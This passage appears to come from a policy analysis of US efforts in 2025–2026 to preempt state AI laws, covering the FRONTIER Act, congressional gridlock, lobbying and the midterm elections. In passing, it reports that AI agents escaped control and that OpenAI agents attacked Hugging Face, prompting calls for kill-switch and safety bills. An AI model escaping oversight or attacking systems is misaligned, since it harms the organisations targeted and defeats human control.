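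An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point four days later in an article quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Without a federal statute overriding state AI laws, the task force had to rely on the Constitution or existing federal law. The argument that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce is difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, whose farmers would bear most of the cost.

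On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

By then, Colorado had already scaled back its 2024 act, which regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notifying the people affected. EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had postponed the act in August 2025, before the order was issued.

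The order evidently gave states a reason to avoid litigation, but several others still enacted AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

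### The White House recommendation

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House released on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the White House asks Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a non-binding list of recommendations.

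States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. They would also keep control of zoning for data centres and of their own governments' use of AI. They would lose three powers:

- to regulate AI development, which the White House calls "inherently interstate" and important to foreign policy;
- to place undue burdens on the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
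- to penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

The third item would affect much more than disclosure rules. If a customer used an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, a state might be unable to punish the agent's developer, even if the developer had been careless about safeguards.

R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the proposal as clear instructions to Congress. For frontier developers, however, the recommendation is closer to a ban on state rules than to the single national standard its title promises, because the standard would have contained almost no requirements. The framework asks Congress not to create a new federal body to make AI rules, and it proposes no audits or incident reports. The closest it comes is asking that national security agencies be able to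 understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers.

### The Obernolte–Trahan clauses

Jay Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Their June 2026 draft offered preemption in return for federal duties on developers. DLA Piper quotes their argument that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it.

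The draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated what happens after a developer makes a model available, and their general laws and court-made remedies would have remained in force. The bar would have lasted three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says this limit would force Congress to stay engaged. The provision on outside safety assessments would have expired on the same schedule, so each party would have needed Congress to act again to keep the provision it wanted.

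Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but "preempt" two other California laws. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no such distinction, and the states could not have enforced their own laws in either case. This contradicts the Washington Examiner's report that the draft would not override the frontier laws.

The federal draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce. It had no binding substitute for the two other laws. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, while the draft would have excused small and open-source developers. The other requires watermarks on AI-generated images, sound and video, for which a federal agency would have developed voluntary standards instead.

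The scope of the clause was also uncertain. If a state required chatbots to discourage self-harm, a company might have to change how it trained its model, and a court would then have to decide whether the law regulated development or use. Bullock found no earlier preemption statute with the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have had no close precedent. The draft also barred state rules on any model but placed federal duties only on frontier developers. A state could not have set safety rules for training a small model specialised in designing viruses, and the federal rules would not have covered that model either.

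House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted.

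The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the three frontier laws and others closely related to them. Several policy experts welcomed the change in statements carried by Capitol Releases. The narrower clause was close to what Bullock had called "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces a state rule only where it sets a federal rule on the same subject.

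The July clause has no expiry date, unlike the June version. It also applies to developers of any AI model, while the bill's own duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Developers would not have had to report incidents involving those models to the Commerce Department, and a state that lowered its own threshold to cover them would probably have broken federal law. The bill would apparently have let a state require developers to isolate their test networks, since that is not disclosure, auditing or reporting, but the state could not have sent an auditor to check compliance.

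### The move to a floor

Trahan's November revision replaced this clause with what her office calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Hashim and colleagues reported that the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What states could no longer regulate | Federal rule in its place | Duration |
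|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Most AI models and systems | None | Ten years, later five |
| White House recommendation, March 2026 | AI development, and some uses and penalties | A minimal standard with no new regulator | No limit stated |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Development of any AI model | Disclosure and audits for frontier developers | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Rules on the same subjects, above 10^26 operations | Permanent |
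| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Nothing stricter than the federal rule | A stronger version of the July duties | Full text not yet published |

The November election probably explains much of the shift. Preemption had been a condition of Republican support, and sponsors who expected Democratic majorities in January had less reason to offer it in advance. Schiff and Jacobs both represent California, so a single standard would have required them to ask colleagues to override a law of their own state. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations also asked the Senate for a strong floor and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. After AI agents escaped that summer, giving up state powers for a disclosure law also seemed less worthwhile. The sponsors may still have to give up the floor, since a bill needs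 Republican votes to pass the Senate.

A floor also creates a drafting problem, because someone must decide which law is more protective. A state might require a report within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. A court that compared the laws as a whole might discard the state's shorter deadline, while a court that compared them provision by provision would hold the company to the stricter parts of both. Federal medical privacy rules have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. They allow state laws to be "more stringent" and define the phrase point by point. For example, a state law can qualify by giving patients more access to their own records. An AI statute could define "more protective" in the same way.

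### Conflict and cost

Companies most often object that state laws create a patchwork. Bullock, who favours a federal law, described the disclosure provisions of the three frontier laws as "substantially identical". A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, and none of the laws requires anything that another forbids. California's law also lets state officials accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule. The main differences are extra requirements, such as New York's filings and Illinois's audits.

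State laws could become less alike. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $30 million, and the governor insisted on bringing it closer to California's. A different governor might have signed the original. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California's judgement of "unreasonable risk" would have governed models that people use throughout the country, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate version for one state. This is a better argument for a single standard than the cost of paperwork, because it concerns who should set the rules for the whole country. California accepts the same argument on a smaller scale, since SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the same subject.

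The trade group's figures are less persuasive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Most of these laws have little to do with training frontier models, and a count of bills does not show that the laws conflict. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that (94%) is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expected from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

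No frontier developer appears to have published its own costs under these laws. At a generous guess, each state law would add 2,000 hours of work a year at $150 an hour, or $300,000. Fifty such laws would cost $15 million a year, about 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Fifty separate audits, or one state's order to delay a model, would cost far more, but only Illinois requires audits and no state yet requires delays.

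A stronger argument for federal action is that states are limited in what they can enforce. Bullock pointed out that xAI met California's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the AI companies will choose and pay. Bullock expected auditors to compete for this work by being undemanding. The Commerce Department could write and update such rules. But this argument supports a federal law whether or not it overrides state laws, because one that only set minimum standards would also bring in the department.

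### Pressure on Congress

State laws have influenced what Congress writes. Bullock says some of the June draft's disclosure provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. State laws also gave the industry a reason to seek a federal statute, which is how Obernolte came to sponsor audits. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Peters, the former opponent of SB 1047, praising uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

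But a company that dislikes state rules can also ask Congress simply to override them. The industry's allies tried this first, in the budget bill, and sought a bargain only after that failed. State laws can also reduce the pressure on Congress to act, because they leave it fewer problems to fix.

Congress has overridden some earlier state technology laws and left others in place. In 2002 California required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Every other state had copied that law by 2018, and Congress still has not passed a general notification law. In 2003 California passed a law that would have let people sue over unsolicited commercial email. Before it took effect, Congress passed a weaker national law that displaced most of it. Emails reach every state at once and the 2003 law threatened costly lawsuits, whereas companies adapted to the notification requirement.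 So far the frontier AI laws resemble the notification law, but that would change if a state passed something like SB 1047.

### What would settle the question

Some of this dispute depends on facts that nobody has yet collected. Developers could publish what each state law costs them, or identify two legal duties that they cannot both meet. Courts could rule on how far a state may regulate development outside its borders, and a broad ruling against the states would make preemption largely unnecessary. It will be harder to argue that states lack the capacity if the Illinois audits uncover faults in 2028 and companies correct them, and easier if auditors approve frameworks as thin as xAI's.

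Congress could write a test of this kind into the law. For example, state audit rules might lapse only after the Commerce Department had licensed auditors and received their first reports, and take effect again if the department stopped enforcing its own rules. The June draft's three-year limit was a cruder safeguard, because it would have suspended state laws from the first day, before any federal audit. Such a test would address the fear that Congress will replace working state laws with an empty federal one. It would not satisfy people who think voters in one state should never set the terms for the whole country, or those who think a state should always be free to protect its residents better than Congress does.

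## Why the bills have stalled in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced more AI bills in recent years, but very few have become law. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, counted at least 75 AI bills in the 117th Congress (2021–2022), six of which became law. Counts for 2023 and 2024 depend heavily on what they include. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 171 proposed bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, while VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, cites a Brennan Center count of just over 150 for both years together.

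| Congress | Source of the count | Bills introduced | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | Harris | At least 75 | 6 |
| 118th (2023–24) | Stanford HAI | 392 | 4 in 2024 |
| 118th (2023–24) | VCU RISE | Over 150 | None |
| 119th (2025–26), to about February 2026 | Legis1 | 145 | 1 |

The last row comes from Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Stanford HAI's yearly figures go back to 2016 and show the number of proposed bills almost tripling between 2022 and 2024. The laws passed from 2017 to 2020 include the two that set up the national security commission and the National AI Initiative. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition counted 27 US AI laws from 2016 to 2024. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covered one more year but counted only 25, because the method had changed.

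AI bills as a group have done about as well as other bills. Congress enacts only 1 or 2% of all the bills its members introduce, and four out of 221 is 1.8%. Harris's figures give 8%, which is well above average. These counts can also understate how many AI proposals become law, because sponsors often move their text into a larger bill that is counted as a single law.

None of the enacted laws requires a frontier AI developer to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident.

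### Seven explanations

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies a lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle to a comprehensive law. That is true but mostly restates the problem. More specific explanations predict which bills should fail and which should pass.

| Explanation | Bills should fail when | Bills should pass when |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping committees | They cover many subjects | One committee can handle them |
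| The 60-vote rule and scarce time | They leave committee with determined opponents | No senator objects, or they join a must-pass bill |
| Lack of expertise | They need technical judgement | Members have had time to learn |
| Industry influence | Companies oppose them | Companies support them |
| Deadlock over state laws | They settle what states may regulate | They leave state laws alone |
| Presidential opposition | The president is against them | The president wants them |
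| Low public concern | Few voters care | Concern rises sharply |

One explanation is that AI bills are divided among many committees, and every chair who receives part of a bill can delay it or ask for changes. According to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, AI falls within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen congressional committees. The text of an early bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, shows that the House sent it to the committees on energy and commerce, science, education, foreign affairs, the judiciary and government oversight. Each could consider the parts within its own field.

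Drafters can avoid many committee referrals by narrowing a bill's scope. The 2017 bill went to six committees because it would have had an advisory panel study subjects ranging from rural development to foreign competition. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had cut down to a single subject, went to only two. It still had not reached a vote in the House by December.

Under the Senate's rules, passing a contested bill takes time as well as votes. If opponents insist, the majority leader must file a motion for cloture, wait a day for the vote, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. A contested bill can go through this twice, once before the Senate takes it up and once before the final vote. One bill can occupy the Senate for more than a week, time the leader could otherwise use to confirm judges or fund the government. Leaders therefore avoid starting on bills that might fail. According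 to Government Technology, party leaders in general may not try to move a member's bill if they doubt it can pass.

A shortage of expertise in Congress is a less plausible explanation than it was in 2017, because members have since heard from hundreds of witnesses. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The 2026 bills are also much more technical than earlier ones, with compute thresholds, rules for auditors and definitions of loss of control. Members may still rely too much on the companies for information. Industry supplied 13% of the witnesses in the 115th Congress and 37% in the 119th, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%.

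### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose over the same years from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to just over $3 million. Meta spent far more, about $26 million in 2025, although its total also covers subjects such as child safety and competition law. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

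Campaign money arrived later and in larger amounts. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million on hand at the start of 2026. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants one national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws.

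Its chief opponent is Public First, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They set out to raise $50 million for candidates who favour AI safeguards, less than half of what the rival group raised in its first few months. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In early 2024 the super PAC Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, who lost the primary. Most members of Congress never faced such a campaign, but they could see that they might. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that the cryptocurrency industry had wanted.

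This comparison shows that campaign money can help an industry get a law as well as stop one. It also makes it harder to blame money for the whole stalemate on AI, because the industry's main request, a federal law to override state AI rules, failed 99 to 1 in the Senate in July 2025 and again in that year's defence bill. Money may be much more effective at blocking laws than at passing them when state governments and voters oppose the industry.

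### Public concern

Public opinion changed most after ChatGPT's release. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it was still about half in 2025. In a Gallup poll that year, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

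A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). AP-NORC reported that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026).

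These questions measure how many people are worried, not how many will base their vote on the issue. A member who ignores a worry that 73% of voters share may lose nothing if those voters choose candidates based on prices or immigration. A small industry that cares about little else can have more influence. Congress may therefore have done nothing in 2026 because voters gave the issue low priority, even though many were worried about it.

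### The privacy bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing than any frontier AI bill has. It would have limited what companies could do with personal data and required the largest data holders to assess the harm their algorithms might cause. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. The bill had an unusual amount of support, since leaders of both parties on the committee had written it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it went no further.

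Disputes over state law and enforcement stopped the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the protections her state already had. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak and did not take it up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, opposed letting individuals sue companies that broke the law.

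The deadlock over state laws best explains why privacy legislation stalled. Industry influence also contributed, and the two are connected. Republicans would accept a right to sue only if the law replaced state rules, and Californians would give up their state's rules only for a federal law at least as strong. Several other explanations don't fit. Joe Biden, then president, had called for stronger privacy protection, and Congress had debated the subject for more than two decades. The 60-vote rule never came into play because neither chamber held a vote.

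A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, met the same dispute in 2024. It lost its committee markup over the right to sue and expired with that Congress, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by the summer of 2022, and twenty had such laws in force by January 2026. Each new state law gave companies another reason to want a single standard, and gave another state's delegation a law to defend. If AI follows the same course, the compromise will become harder to reach the longer Congress waits.

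### Two results from one committee meeting

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) a permanent basis in law, and the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. It also approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act that day, a bill from Ted Cruz and Klobuchar on intimate images published without consent, which was the only one of the three to become law.

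The institute bill's failure is hard to blame on the industry. That October more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. The bill's standards and tests were voluntary, and Biden's administration, which had created the institute, wanted to keep it.

Timing was a bigger obstacle, because the committee acted only a day or two before the Senate's August recess in an election year. Chuck Schumer gave the bills no floor time in the autumn, and they could have passed quickly only if every senator agreed or if negotiators attached them to a larger bill. After the November election, Republicans who disliked the institute only had to wait until January, when their party would control the White House and both chambers. The party's platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive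 order on AI.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act nearly failed under the same congressional calendar. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act on it. Negotiators then put it in a year-end spending package, but Republican leaders dropped it when they cut back the package, which Trump and Elon Musk had attacked for other reasons. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, again by unanimous consent, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May.

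The Take It Down Act faced few obstacles. Teenage victims described how classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them, which gave members concrete examples of the harm. The bill required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce that rule without a new agency. States could keep their own laws against the images. Meta, Google and other large companies supported the bill, and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for it. Civil liberties groups warned that people would use the 48-hour deadline to get lawful speech taken down, but few members shared that concern.

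This case shows that the ordinary Senate process can handle an AI bill when nobody with a vote strongly objects. Because so many obstacles were missing at once, it cannot show which of them matters most. A frontier bill will probably face strong objections because it regulates a small number of powerful companies to prevent disasters that mostly have not happened, and even its supporters disagree about who should regulate them.

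### September 2026

The hardest test of two explanations, low public concern and industry resistance, came in September 2026. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to warn publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. Some company leaders wanted development to slow down. If either explanation had been sufficient, Congress should have acted.

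Members responded with proposals, including Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's planned AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three to advance. Solender reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do.

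Senate leaders gave several reasons why a bill might not advance. Thune, now majority leader, told Roll Call that he was still working with Klobuchar on a bill but was unsure whether it would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote and pointed to the short time left. Cruz said his committee was working hard toward a possible AI markup, but doubted that the parties would agree. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch that Tuesday had not covered AI regulation in depth.

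On 16 September, ten House members from both parties asked the chamber's leaders to act before a six-week recess that would last until after Election Day. Their letter, which Lori Trahan's office published, said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. Saxena counted 11 that had cleared committee during the summer. But the broad frontier proposals were further behind than these smaller bills. In August, The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that no federal framework had cleared committee.

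Lack of time was only part of the reason. On the day of the letter, the House passed a bill on one of AI's effects, data centres' demand for electricity. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, but the regulators could reject it. As the Senate began its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take.

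The House leadership could therefore find time for a weak bill on a subject that affects what voters pay each month, but it did not want to use that time for frontier safety. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump had dismissed the danger. Their opposition was probably the immediate reason the House held no vote. Senate leaders were less hostile, but no proposal there had enough support in both parties to justify a week of debate.

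The argument over state laws made agreement harder. Trahan and Jay Obernolte's bill was the most developed proposal, but because it limited state laws, it lost the support of some Democrats and safety groups that might otherwise have campaigned for it. Cruz would need Cantwell's help for a bipartisan markup, but she opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and was not part of the talks with Thune and Klobuchar.

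Solender observed that crises now produce most of the large bipartisan laws. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The attacks of 2026 had not killed anyone, and their main victims were organisations. They prompted bills and letters but apparently did not make leaders change their plans. An accident that shut down hospitals might have a different effect, though nobody can know in advance how large it would need to be.

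### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

Trump wrote that September that he could not recall the leaders of an industry calling for regulation that might bankrupt them. Company leaders have asked for regulation since 2023, but a general request commits a company to little. Its actions on a specific legal text are better evidence of whether it supports regulation.

OpenAI has often sought weaker rules in specific legislation than its leaders have called for in public. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create a federal licensing requirement. *Time* reported a month later that the company had already lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models like GPT-3 as high-risk in the AI Act. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In November 2026 Brockman signed the post that called for limits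 on superintelligence. Yet he had helped finance Leading the Future, and in 2025 he and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

Some of these positions are compatible, since a company can want one strict federal rule and oppose fifty state rules, and Brockman's donations were personal. But together, the positions and donations make a strict federal rule less likely, because they weaken the states that put pressure on Congress and help politicians who oppose federal regulation.

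Anthropic had a more consistent record until October 2026. It opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, endorsed California's SB 53 that September, and paid for Public First's advocacy. Then *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte had written before the summer's attacks made safety a prominent issue.

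The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but it sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could not set those standards later or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected, as he had to the Illinois audits, that evaluators would compete by being undemanding.

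If the department wanted to block a model, it would have to do the following.

1. It would petition a federal court and explain in detail why the model was dangerous. It could not simply rely on an evaluator's findings.
2. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
3. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

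Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might do so anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left out that requirement on purpose. The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, including the one Anthropic had endorsed, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

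Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because in March a court had temporarily blocked the administration's measures against the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had come to fear rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Court review does not have to be slow, since federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day. The one-sided list of harms is a larger problem, but Congress could fix it without giving up the protection against political retaliation.

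Hashim says some of the draft's provisions improve on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

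The episode suggests that a company can influence Congress by offering busy members a finished text, as well as by blocking bills. If they pass it, the company gets a law it can accept, and Congress may consider the subject closed. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing research institute, argued that a law that displaces many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

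### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. A Democratic Speaker will decide which bills reach the House floor, where a simple majority can pass them. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Johnson and Thune will no longer be able to block a vote on a bill by leaving it off the calendar.

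Some Democrats had worried that Republicans would use the weeks before January to pass a bill they preferred, such as the one from Thune and Klobuchar. Hashim and Irwin thought that bill was far from agreement. They expected none of the new proposals to pass in 2026, and none had by early December.

The change of control leaves the Senate's 60-vote rule in place. Democrats went into the election with 47 seats, counting two independents who sit with them, and needed at least 51 for control because a Republican vice president breaks ties. With 51 seats, they would need nine Republican votes to end debate and 16 to reach the 67 required to override a veto. Each additional seat would lower both numbers by one. An override also requires two thirds of the House.

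Trump therefore keeps much of his influence. Democrats could try to attach AI rules to the defence bill or a spending bill, which he would find harder to veto. He might also sign a law that made the promises in his own Accord legally binding, since the Accord's text allows for that. But Republican senators will be reluctant to vote for anything he calls a hoax.

Democrats also have to choose among their own plans. By October Cantwell had her framework, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer were preparing what became the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan had added a bill on liability. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted public jobs for people who lose their jobs to AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence. Hashim and Irwin reported that party leaders were annoyed that Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act without going through them. But Hakeem Jeffries, the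 House Democratic leader, had publicly cited her work as an example of what the party was doing.

In September, Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to address the problem of overlapping committees by creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, and the committee can bring together members who would otherwise work on separate parts of a bill.

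The usefulness of a select committee on AI would depend on its powers. In 2002 the House had a nine-member select committee assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and it became law that November. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired Energy and Commerce, resisted losing control of the subject, and the new committee could hold hearings but not write legislation. An AI committee with the same limits would add to the many study groups Congress has already had.

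A select committee in the Senate would face the same resistance, because it would take work from the Commerce Committee just as Cantwell is due to become its chair. The Senate overcame such objections in 1976, when it created a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. The new committee could write legislation, and it took over some intelligence matters from older committees. But the FRONTIER Act stalled even though only two House committees were involved, so a new committee in either chamber would remove one of the smaller obstacles.

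Democrats need about nine Republicans, who will probably ask for limits on state laws in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell became serious about overriding state rules on frontier models. Jacobs and Beyer disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override those rules. The privacy bill failed over a similar trade in 2022, when Democrats also controlled both chambers and had a president who wanted a law.
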